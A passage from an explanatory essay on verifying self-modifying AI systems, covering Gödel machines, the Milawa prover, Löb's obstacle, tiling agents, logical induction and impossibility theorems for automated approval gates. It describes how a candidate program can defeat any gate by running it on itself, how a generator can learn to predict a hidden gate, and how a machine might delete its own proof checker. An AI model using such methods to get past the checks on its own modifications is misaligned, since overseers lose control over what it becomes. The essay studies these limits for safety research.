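where both sides refer to the same moment, slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. The right-hand side covers everything the machine would do if it did not switch, including the better rewrites that its search might find later. If a rewrite is worth 10 but further searching would on average be worth 15, the inequality is false and the machine waits.

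Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal in the sense that executing it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem follows almost directly from the condition for switching. It doesn't guarantee that the new program is the best possible one, or even that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the conclusion may still be false of an actual machine, because consistent axioms can describe the hardware incorrectly.

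Schmidhuber considers whether a harmless first rewrite could prepare the way for a destructive one. He argues that a proof that the first rewrite is useful already covers every later rewrite it leads to, because the utility function counts rewards until the end of the machine's life. For the same reason, the machine may replace its utility function only if the replacement is better by the old function's standard. This rules out the chess program's trick of awarding itself a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about agents that predict their own modified behaviour gives a similar result.

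But this design does not guarantee that the machine will keep requiring proofs. Schmidhuber notes that it may delete its proof searcher to save time if the best course is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. The design also preserves the designers' rules only to the extent that the utility function expresses them. Suppose an archive program built this way earns reward for free space and pays a penalty for each lost file. It would accept a rewrite that occasionally destroys the last copy of a file if the extra space were worth more than the expected penalty. The design permits a utility function based on the worst case, which could prevent this. However, if the worst case included fires or disk failures, a careful routine and a careless one might score the same.

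### Why useful proofs about learning systems are hard to find

The design doesn't need a predictable environment. Its axioms may specify only that the environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions, and the proof is then about expected reward. Similarly, one can prove that a bet at two to one on a fair coin is favourable without knowing how the coin will land. Schmidhuber also considers unreliable hardware, on which every statement, even a theorem, holds only with some probability.

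Wu and colleagues observe that, in practice, it is hard to obtain the required model and proof for changes to a complex learning system. Suppose a machine tries to prove that its neural network will do better if training changes the weights in smaller steps. The effect depends on data the network hasn't processed and on millions of successive adjustments. If the axioms constrain the data only loosely, the change will probably be harmful under some distribution they permit, so the claim can't be proved. Axioms that constrain the data tightly may well be wrong. The machine must also prove that the change is better than anything its continued search would yield, which is a claim about its own future discoveries.

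Some proofs are much easier, since the machine only has to show which utility is greater, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install. This rewrite is worthwhile whatever the exact value of the machine's future. Similarly, if an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30, it may be able to prove that it should set off now and work out the details of the route later. Speeding up a subroutine leaves its answers unchanged, and the trip to the shops has an obvious benefit. Most improvements to a learning system have neither advantage, because they change its answers in ways that help on some inputs and hurt on others.

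Schmidhuber's group had earlier built learners that modified themselves on empirical evidence. Their method checked from time to time whether the rate of reward had risen since each surviving modification, and undid any that failed this test. These learners solved a difficult task in an environment they could only partly observe, but the method doesn't prove that a modification is useful. The paper on the Gödel machine leaves open the practical question of which general theorems designers should supply as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

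In papers from 2011 and 2012, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked towards an implementation. They built a virtual machine for self-referential code and studied how a running program can represent and inspect itself. A program must be able to do this before it can prove anything about its own rewrites, but this ability doesn't make proofs about learning any shorter.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

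Proof works much better when the programs that change are themselves proof checkers. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed for his 2009 doctorate, starts with a checker that accepts only proofs with every elementary step written out. The user can replace this checker with another through a command called *switch*, but must first prove what Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the fidelity claim. The claim is, roughly, that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, a fully detailed proof exists that the original checker would accept, which is the condition for a faithful gate.

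Milawa has eleven levels, so it replaces its checker ten times. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules of logic, one of which does in a single step what takes eight at level 1. Later levels add reasoning about equality, splitting a problem into cases, and rewriting expressions with known equations. At level 11, a single step can carry out a sequence of search strategies, so the checker has become a theorem prover.

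Davis needed the intermediate levels because the direct route was too long. The proof that level 2 is faithful uses 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes, and a proof of the final level in elementary steps would have been impractically large. Davis and Myreen show the effect of the levels on one moderately difficult proof, with size measured in the small pairs from which Milawa builds all its data:

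| Level of checker | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ran out of room, with over 25 gigabytes allocated | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

The finished prover never has to produce the long proofs that its shortcuts replace. Moore explains in *Milawa* that Davis proved these proofs exist, and that the trusted checker verified his argument. According to the project's page on Kookamara, Davis used the final prover to find the proofs that justify each level, including its own. This isn't circular, because the original checker can check the whole chain from the bottom. An untrusted successor may supply the argument for its own installation as long as something already trusted checks it.

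All of this depends on the original checker. Davis and Myreen examined it with HOL4, a separate theorem prover with a stronger logic. They proved that Milawa's rules of inference lead only to true statements, and that the 1,700 lines of its core program follow those rules. They also built a small runtime system called Jitawa and proved that its 8,200 machine instructions execute the core correctly, according to a mathematical model of an x86 processor. Their final theorem is that, for every possible input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas.

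The input can include any sequence of switches, so the theorem covers every checker that Milawa could ever install, not just the ten replacements that Davis wrote. Davis and Myreen proved this claim about all possible successors for a real program, down to its machine code. One would want the same kind of claim for the archive program.

Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years of programming and proof. Running through all eleven levels on the verified runtime took five days. The work also uncovered two small bugs in the core, even though its creators had deliberately kept it simple and several people had read it carefully. Neither bug seemed to let Milawa prove anything false, but one could have caused undefined behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system.

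Milawa's later checkers accept shorter proofs than the original checker, but because of the fidelity condition, they can't prove anything that the original couldn't in principle prove. The condition guards against false theorems but doesn't ensure that a new checker is useful. As Davis and Myreen remark, a checker that accepts no proofs at all would be safe to install.

Milawa differs greatly from an AI that preserves its goals. It takes no actions whose effects someone would have to predict, and the property it preserves, the truth of formulas in a fixed logic, has an exact definition. Human designers chose every level and planned the proofs. For an AI, the counterpart of the fidelity claim might be that the successor does only what the original would have approved of on full reflection, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula. Milawa is better evidence about the part of a self-modifying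 system that accepts or rejects modifications than about the rest of the system.

### Machine code that changes while it runs

In Milawa, a specific command puts a replacement into effect. Ordinary software can also change its own instructions in the middle of a calculation, such as when a program loads another one or generates machine code to run faster. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, developed a way to verify such programs. Earlier methods assumed that the code in memory stays fixed.

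Those methods typically use Hoare logic, in which a statement means that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. Shao and colleagues treat the instructions as part of the memory that the program can change, so the first condition must specify which instructions are in memory at that point. In Davis and Myreen's model of the x86 processor, for example, a theorem about one addition instruction requires the bytes 48, 03 and 18 to be where the processor will read next.

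A proof may also need to account for the temporary copies of recent instructions that processors keep, because a processor may continue to execute an old copy after the program overwrites the instruction. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen included these copies in his model and proved the correctness of a compiler that generates machine code while a program is running. One version generates all the code at once, and the other generates each part when the program needs it. Jitawa relies on the same line of work because it compiles each new checker before Milawa uses it.

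A verified compiler of this kind can produce an unlimited number of programs that its designers never saw, and the theorem guarantees that each does what its source code specifies. If the source code contains a faulty storage routine, the compiler will correctly translate it into machine code that loses files. For the same reason, these methods can show that a successor matches its description, but not that the description is good. People also have to write the specifications and guide the proofs.

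### Modifications that carry their own proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes making such proofs a general condition for self-modification. *Reflection* is a system's ability to inspect and change itself. Since the 1980s, researchers have built programming languages in which a program can change the rules of its own interpreter, the software that runs it, but these languages made it very hard to predict what a program would do. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that, in one such setting, two expressions are safely interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables. For example, 2 + 2 can't safely be replaced with 4 if a program can inspect how the expressions are written.

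Amin argues that the situation has changed because small, trusted proof checkers now work on large projects and language models can propose modifications together with proofs. Her scheme has a *substrate* (the system that changes), a *proposer* and a gate. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody needs to trust it.

In her main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below. The rule for applying a function is ordinary data one level up, so a program can ask to change it. The gate permits only *conservative extensions*, which must preserve the result of everything that already worked but may give meaning to expressions that had none. The gate accepts a modification that lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. It rejects one that would double every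 numerical result, because it cannot be proved to be a conservative extension. The program Lean checks the proofs.

Induction again extends the conclusion to any number of modifications. If each version agrees with its predecessor wherever the predecessor gave a result, the millionth version agrees with the original wherever the original gave one.

The gate's policy can also change, but only through the gate one level up. In the archive program, the twelfth modification would have had to pass this higher gate to weaken the lower one. This helps only if the higher gate has a suitable policy, and adding levels just postpones the question of who chose that policy. The system still needs a part that the proposer can't alter, which in Amin's scheme is the proof checker.

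Amin gives no figure for the human effort involved. She presents the scheme as a research direction and leaves open questions such as which combinations of substrate and gate can't work at all. Conservative extension suits her example, a programming language, because users want old programs to keep working. But an AI that improves usually has to change some of its old answers because they were wrong, and this policy would preserve every old answer. A round of training that corrects one kind of mistake in a neural network may also alter its answers to millions of other questions. To accept such a change, the gate would need a policy that separates corrections from corruptions, and somebody would have to define that difference exactly before a proposer could prove anything about it.

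## Reasoning about a successor more capable than its verifier

Even with an exact specification, a gate cannot work out what a successor will do if the successor reasons better than the gate does, because that would require reasoning as well as the successor. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since anyone who could would have played as well as Deep Blue. But they had good reason to expect strong play, because they knew that it searched through possible continuations and chose moves that led to good positions.

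In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent. They named this kind of reasoning after Vernor Vinge, who had remarked that authors cannot write convincingly about characters much smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already made such reasoning a requirement in their 2013 paper on *tiling agents*, which approve successors that share their goals and their way of deciding, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe the requirement as being able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, without predicting its actions.

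Experiments can't replace this reasoning. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein pointed out that a young AI may have to judge whether a rewrite will still work as intended once the AI is far more intelligent than people and operates on other planets. Nobody can simulate those conditions without already having the later system's resources.

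### The step that the incumbent cannot take

Suppose the archive program P₀ considers a successor P₁ that moves millions of files between disks according to plans too complicated for P₀ to follow. P₁ deletes a copy only after finding a proof that the deletion is safe, which means that the file keeps a readable copy or that its owner asked for the deletion. Both programs write their proofs in the same formal system T, which consists of axioms and rules of inference and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. P₀ installs a successor only if it can prove in T that all the successor's deletions will be safe. It might reason as follows:

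1. P₁ makes a deletion only if there is a proof in T that the deletion is safe.
2. If there is a proof in T that a deletion is safe, then the deletion is safe.
3. Hence all of P₁'s deletions are safe.

P₀ can prove the first statement from P₁'s code. The second is a case of the principle "if φ is provable in T, then φ". The designers presumably believe this principle, or they would have chosen a different system. But P₀ has to prove it in T, and Löb's theorem (1955) rules out any useful proof. By the theorem, if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T also proves φ. P₀ needs the principle for every deletion P₁ might consider, including deleting the last copy of a contract. If T proved all these cases, it would also prove that every such deletion is safe.

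The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Let φ be the statement that deleting the contract's last copy is safe, and assume that T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers lets us construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable in T, then φ". Then:

1. Suppose that S is provable. T can then also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce.
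2. S and "S is provable" together imply φ, so φ is provable as well.
3. By assumption, if φ is provable, then φ. So if S is provable, then φ.
4. All this reasoning can take place within T. Its conclusion is equivalent to S, so S is provable.
5. From steps 3 and 4, φ follows, and T proves it.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, the principle is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

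P₀ can still accept any particular proof that P₁ shows it, since it can check each line and reach the conclusion itself. Löb's theorem blocks only the general claim about proofs that nobody has found yet. But if P₀ had to check every proof before P₁ could act, P₁ would never replace P₀ and could act no faster than P₀ could check.

P₀ couldn't approve even an exact copy of itself by this reasoning, so the argument doesn't depend on P₁ being more capable. Fallenstein calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent that acts only on proofs won't adopt bad goals, because it can't prove that doing so leads to good outcomes, but it also can't prove that a successor with the same good goals will do well.

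### Logics that get weaker

The incumbent can get round the obstacle by using a stronger logic than its successor. Let T₀ be the original system, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever is provable in T₀ is true. An incumbent that reasons in T₁ can take the second step for a successor that reasons in T₀. T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. A program that starts with T₅₀₀ can therefore have a chain of 500 successors, each with a weaker logic than the one before. The last reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind.

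The designers could start with a much larger number. This would make little difference to managing files, because the systems differ only in what they prove about provability and its consequences. The designers could also start with a system that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest. An incumbent with this combined system can choose a successor with any numbered system, even the trillionth, but each later successor must use a lower-numbered one. Mathematicians can extend the numbering further beyond the finite numbers, but every descending sequence still ends after finitely many steps.

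A large enough starting number might therefore be an acceptable engineering solution. It's less satisfactory as an account of self-trust, because a program meant to become more capable has to adopt a weaker logic each time it modifies itself. Two programs also can't trust each other this way, since each would need a stronger system than the other's.

Another solution keeps the logic but changes the requirement, as Milawa does when it replaces its proof checker. P₀ could prove that P₁ makes only deletions whose safety is *provable in T*, instead of proving that P₁ makes only safe deletions. P₀ can prove this from P₁'s code without the problematic second step, and the chain can continue indefinitely if every version applies the same requirement.

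This works well for a rule about individual actions, such as the archive program's. It is less useful if the incumbent has to weigh what its successor will achieve. Suppose P₀ must decide whether to free some space itself or leave the job to P₁. P₀ can establish only that P₁ will have a proof that its chosen plan is good, and P₀ cannot conclude from this that the plan *is* good.

### One logic for the whole chain

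Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that use the same logic as their successors and can still draw conclusions about what those successors achieve. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they and others refined the work at two workshops, and the resulting technical methods avoid the obstacle but solve the underlying problem only partially. One of these methods, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. The logic has an axiom of this form:

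If φ(κ) is provable and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).

So an agent can rely on the proofs of its successor, but it has to reduce κ by one when it does so.

Suppose each version of the archive program runs for one step and then hands over to the next. Each version must prove that nobody loses a last copy within κ steps of its own start, and P₁ will continue only if it has such a proof. From this, P₀ can conclude that P₁ is safe for κ − 1 steps, though not for κ. P₀ can check directly that its own single step is safe. The two results together cover κ steps from P₀'s start, which is what P₀ had to prove. P₁ can then reason the same way about P₂, using the same logic.

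We can check from outside the logic that it proves only true statements, if its ordinary axioms are true. If κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect, so all theorems are true. If all theorems are true when κ is n, then the new axiom is true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from it. By induction, the theorems are true for every value of κ. Since P₀'s proof doesn't depend on any particular value, the archive is safe for any number of steps.

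But the agents themselves cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If they could, they could apply the axiom to the statement 0 = 1, which does not mention κ, and prove that their own logic is consistent. The method also works better when the goal is to avoid something than when it is to achieve something. Suppose the program has to move a contract off a failing disk, and the designers require a proof that this will happen within κ steps. The proof must hold even if κ is 0, so the program has to move the contract immediately. It can't justify waiting five steps for a better disk, even if it has good reasons to wait.

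Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox*, also from 2013, shows what can go wrong with a more generous axiom that lets each version treat whatever the next version proves as true, without reducing κ. Each version may either move the contract now or leave the job to its successor, but it may do either only after proving that somebody will eventually move the contract. Version 1 knows that version 2 will act only after proving this, and it treats whatever version 2 proves as true. Version 1 has therefore proved that somebody will move the contract, so it leaves the job to version 2. Version 2 reasons the same way about version 3, and so on, until the disk fails with the contract still on it.

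Every version followed its rules. The failure came from the whole chain, in which each version trusted the next and none had to act. The example also shows that consistency is not enough, because a consistent logic can still have false theorems. Reducing κ at each handover rules out this endless postponement, but it also rules out reasonable delays.

### Reflection in a working theorem prover

These constructions were first worked out on paper, and Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) later implemented some of them in HOL4, the theorem prover that Davis and Myreen used to verify Milawa. HOL4 uses higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties of a thing as well as about the thing itself.

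Fallenstein and Kumar wanted theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They built a model of higher-order logic inside HOL4. The model is a collection of sets that gives every statement of the logic a definite meaning, and every provable statement is true in it. They then showed how to ensure that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so if φ is provable, it is also true in the ordinary sense.

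Löb's theorem means that this requires an extra assumption. To construct the model, Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume a *large cardinal*, a set so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. To extend the method to systems that replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Their *model polymorphism* resembles the use of κ, because it involves proving statements about an unspecified level of the hierarchy.

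Many set theorists consider such assumptions plausible, so they may not be the main practical problem. Reviewers said the work lacked a case study of a self-updating system. The implementation shows that a computer can check this kind of reasoning, but not how much work it would take to verify an actual chain of agents.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

An AI in the real world would be uncertain about most things, so it could rarely prove that an action leads to a good outcome. Fallenstein accepted this in the MIRI interview and called the purely logical agent a toy model. But she doubted the obstacle would disappear once agents used probabilities, because similar self-referential arguments apply to simple forms of probabilistic reasoning.

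For example, let G be the sentence "this system gives G a probability below 0.5". Suppose the system always gives a probability of 1 to true statements about its own probabilities and 0 to false ones. Then any probability it gives G leads to a contradiction. If it gives G a probability below 0.5, G is true, so it should give G a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.5 or more, G is false, so it should give G a probability of 0.

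Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by allowing a very small imprecision. Under their principle of *probabilistic reflection*, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system is certain that it lies between a and b. The system can then give G a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that this probability lies between any two limits on either side of 0.5, such as 0.499 and 0.501, however close they are, but is unsure whether the probability is below 0.5. Christiano and colleagues proved that an assignment of probabilities can satisfy this principle for all sentences at once.

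This is much stronger self-knowledge than logic alone permits, but Demski and colleagues note that the system isn't computationally feasible. Fallenstein also found that an agent relying on it can still fall into the procrastination paradox.

Researchers at MIRI later developed *reflective oracles*, which let agents form probabilistic hypotheses about themselves and about agents like them. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) explains why these do not solve the problem of a more capable successor. They rely on an imaginary kind of computation that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with that ability could anticipate everything its successor would do, so it would never have to trust a successor it couldn't predict.

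### Logical induction

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is more realistic because it describes a reasoner that needs time to think. The reasoner may be unsure about a mathematical statement even though the answer follows from what it knows. For example, it may assign a 10% probability to the trillionth decimal digit of π being 7 until it calculates the digit.

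The method works like a market in which every mathematical statement has a contract that pays one unit if the statement is true. The contract's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Simple computer programs act as traders, buying or selling whenever they find a pattern that the prices don't reflect. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the prices come to reflect every pattern that an efficient program can exploit.

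Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, of the statements that it will later give a probability above 0.9, it already expects at least 90% to be true. To see why, suppose today's market price for such statements, conditional on their later price being above 0.9, stayed at 0.7. A trader could repeatedly buy these conditional contracts and sell them later for at least 0.9. Since no trader can make unlimited profits this way, the gap has to close.

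The reasoner doesn't need to know what it will believe or how it will arrive at those beliefs, so the theorem satisfies the requirement that Deep Blue illustrates. It also avoids the contradictions by being slightly imprecise around the threshold. But the theorem is *asymptotic*, meaning it describes the limit as thinking time grows without bound. Traders can exploit a gap any finite number of times before it closes, and the theorem gives no time by which it will close. Demski and colleagues write that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious limitation for a system that must decide on its fortieth modification today, especially if a mistake would be catastrophic.

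Trusting one's later beliefs is also different from trusting one's later actions. Demski mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction. It covers a fixed number of steps and shows that an agent eventually learns to prefer its own choices to those of another program. But the agent must be able to calculate the other program's actions efficiently, so the result doesn't apply to a program smarter than the agent. The agent also gets no direct evidence about the consequences of actions it never takes, which may include rewriting its own code.

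### An agent that leaves decisions to its later self

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would leave its later decisions alone. They say one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent would tile. Demski and colleagues try to supply such a proof for agents that maximise expected utility.

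Many such agents have a reason to modify themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent would rather keep its $10, so it has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss to make sure it will pay. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays without needing to rewrite itself.

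If an updateless agent plans its responses to all possible situations at once, it is easy to prove that it never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification. For every such plan, another produces the same outward behaviour without modification, and the two are equally good if payoffs depend only on behaviour. But no powerful agent could calculate all its responses in advance, and an agent that did would make no later decisions, so it would have none to trust.

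The main theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time. Suppose the archive program can fix at noon what it will do with a certain file at midnight. It compares this with leaving the decision to its midnight self:

1. Fixing the decision at "keep the file" is worth exactly as much as not fixing it and happening to keep the file at midnight.
2. This is worth no more than whatever combination of noon and midnight actions looks best at noon.
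3. The program doesn't know what its midnight self will choose, but it knows that the choice will maximise expected utility. It expects this choice to be at least as good as the best midnight action it can identify at noon.
4. Fixing the decision therefore has no advantage.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They concede that this almost violates the requirement that an agent not have to predict its successor. The program's estimate of its later action's value must be as high as if it had predicted the action, even though it doesn't have to predict it.

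The theorem needs other strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one later decision and can't trigger further modifications. The agent's separate decisions must also be coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it may press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases by assumption.

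Even with all these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to replace its way of deciding, not that it could recognise a better one. The idealised agent has unlimited computing power, so it has little to gain from becoming more capable, whereas a real system modifies itself because its computing power is limited. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent's utility function is the one its designers wanted. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are far from giving significant practical advice. They also expect some restrictions on self-modification to remain in more realistic theorems, because an agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in a finite time.

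Two later papers relax some of the assumptions. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes *Communication & Trust* (2025), in which any action may disrupt the agent's computation with some probability. In earlier work, self-modifying actions were a separate class whose effects were certain. Demski considers the 2025 paper an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* argues that if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, the original argument still holds, except that self-modification may look better by up to ε. It also argues that a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero under certain conditions. But the average can shrink to zero even if errors never stop. If an agent erred at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make a thousand errors in its first million steps, an average of one in a thousand, and the average would keep falling.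 This is reassuring if later versions can correct the errors, but not if a single error could be catastrophic. One version of the argument also requires the agent to explore its environment, but the archive program shouldn't delete a last copy to learn what happens.

### Would a practical system need any of this?

Steinhardt's proposal to use supermartingales instead of logic was one of the main objections to this line of research. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein agreed that this approach allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but she thought proof was still needed. Most modifications would still require extreme confidence, and she knew of no way to get it except formally verified proof.

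Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that formal verification scales badly because it takes a lot of computation and many hours of human work. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would not get bored with long proofs, and that designers might build them so that their intuitions about code were easy to turn into proofs. She expected such an AI to prove theorems about all its own components but not about things like chairs. It could recover from mistakes in image processing, so there it might prove only that the algorithm finishes within a certain number of steps and otherwise rely on experience. Experience would not be enough for the code that checks whether rewrites preserve its goals.

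This division of labour is coherent, but it depends on a clear boundary between the code that checks goals and everything else. If the goals and the image processing are in the same neural network, the designers may not be able to hold them to different standards of proof. If the proofs assume ideal hardware, the AI must also estimate how often real hardware fails. Fallenstein thought it could do this with probabilistic reasoning and error correction.

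In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, another critic asked why anyone should expect future AI to resemble these logical agents. The critic said one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it values positions based on which games it wins. If there were ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant, so the critic thought it might be better to wait until the form of advanced AI became clearer.

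Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection. Someone with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. Knowing this isn't enough to build Deep Blue, but anyone who didn't know it would be too confused about chess to build a good program. He argued that, similarly, someone who can't describe a stable self-modifying agent even assuming unlimited computing power is unlikely to build a realistic one. He admitted that the analogy might not hold. Deep Blue approximated the exhaustive search, but it's much less clear that a neural network approximates an agent that searches for proofs.

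A better argument for the research is that the problem doesn't depend on proofs. One participant in the discussion described an agent that collects information because it expects to make better decisions with it. If the archive program waits for tomorrow's disk report before deleting anything, it relies on its later self to use the report sensibly. Any agent that plans this way needs some justified trust in decisions it can't yet predict. The logical model shows that the obvious justification, "I trust my later conclusions because my methods are reliable", can fail even for an ideal reasoner. But people also rely on their later selves, and manage well enough without solving Löb's obstacle. They lack a justification strong enough for a very long chain of modifications, so the practical importance of the research depends largely on whether such a chain will occur.

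Demski later wrote, in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough, with less suspicious solutions, and that it was better to prove safety properties of the whole system than to demand a logical proof that every action is safe. He also knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. His choice of tools is now closer to Steinhardt's, although he still considers self-trust a central problem. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, he now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

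A commenter on the same post suggested avoiding the hardest part of the problem by keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. The fixed algorithm resembles a gate that no modification can change, and it might make it easier to argue that the AI will end up with desirable properties. Demski was more pessimistic because, if nobody understands what the algorithm has learned, nobody can rule out that it has produced an inner agent with its own views about self-improvement. He added that knowing what the algorithm would eventually converge to isn't enough, because any interesting learning system would take too long to get there.

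## Theorems on what no automated gate can do

Löb's theorem limits what a gate can prove about a successor's proofs, while Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits every automated gate, whatever method it uses. Rice proved that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Behaviour here means which output, if any, a program produces for each input. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 10,000 lines, which are easy to check.

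The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a storage routine is careful, meaning that it never deletes a last copy unasked. To find out whether a program M finishes on an input w, we could write a routine that runs M on w and then deletes the last copy of a contract unasked. This routine is careful exactly when M never finishes on w. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

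Despite the theorem, we can still verify particular routines, and the four-step argument that P₀ is careful remains valid. But every checker gives a wrong answer or no answer for some routines. Because real computers have finite memory, we could in principle run M until it either finished or returned to an earlier state. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states, too many to run through in practice.

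### A candidate that consults the gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues show how to construct a candidate that defeats any given gate. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never finishes. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the incumbent. Let p be an incumbent that outputs 0, and let V be any gate that always finishes with a yes or a no. The candidate q contains a copy of V and works as follows:

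1. It runs V to find out whether V would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

In the first step, q has to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, for much the same reason that a program can print its own text.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p, so V has accepted a candidate that is not an improvement and is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete. V must either accept or reject q, so it can't be both sound and complete.

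A storage routine could do the same to the archive program's checker. It would run the checker on itself, destroy last copies if the checker accepts it, and manage the files carefully and quickly if the checker rejects it. The designers might respond by having the checker reject every routine that contains a copy of the checker. This policy is reasonable because the checker can stay sound, and in this case the only good routine it rejects is one that behaves well because it was rejected. The theorem implies that the checker must make some kind of error, but the designers can choose the less harmful kind.

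Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about a single decision is nearly a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their explicit candidate connects it to a familiar practical problem, in which a generator learns to predict the gate and writes programs to suit it. They also show that an easier task is impossible, where the gate doesn't have to judge every candidate but only find one improvement in the generator's list whenever the list contains one. The generator can offer copies of p and one new candidate, which outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks this candidate, it picks something no better than p, and if it doesn't, it misses the only improvement on the list.

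The paper lists no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed. However, the proof checker Lean has verified its three main theorems. This leaves little doubt about the mathematics, though it can't show how well the model fits real systems.

### Random, hidden and changing gates

A gate that tosses coins also fails, though it is harder to predict. Suppose a gate tosses ten coins and gives the right answer with a probability of at least two-thirds for every candidate. A program without coins could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and accept the candidate if at least half of them lead to acceptance. At least 683 sequences would lead to acceptance for a real improvement, and at most 341 for any other candidate. This program would always be right, which is impossible. The same argument works for any gate that finishes on every sequence of tosses.

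A candidate could do this count itself to calculate its own chance of acceptance, then behave badly if the chance is 50% or more and well if it is lower. The gate would be wrong about this candidate at least half the time.

These results are consistent with the guarantees of statistical gates with an error budget, because the budget limits only false acceptances. Such a gate can still reject any number of good candidates.

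If the designers keep the gate's code secret, the generator can't copy it into a candidate. But the candidate that defeats the gate still exists, and the generator may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. A gate that changes over time has the same weakness, since for every state it can be in, some candidate defeats it. Moser and colleagues point out that their model covers only full automation, so their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though this doesn't mean that people make reliable gates.

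### What a gate can still guarantee

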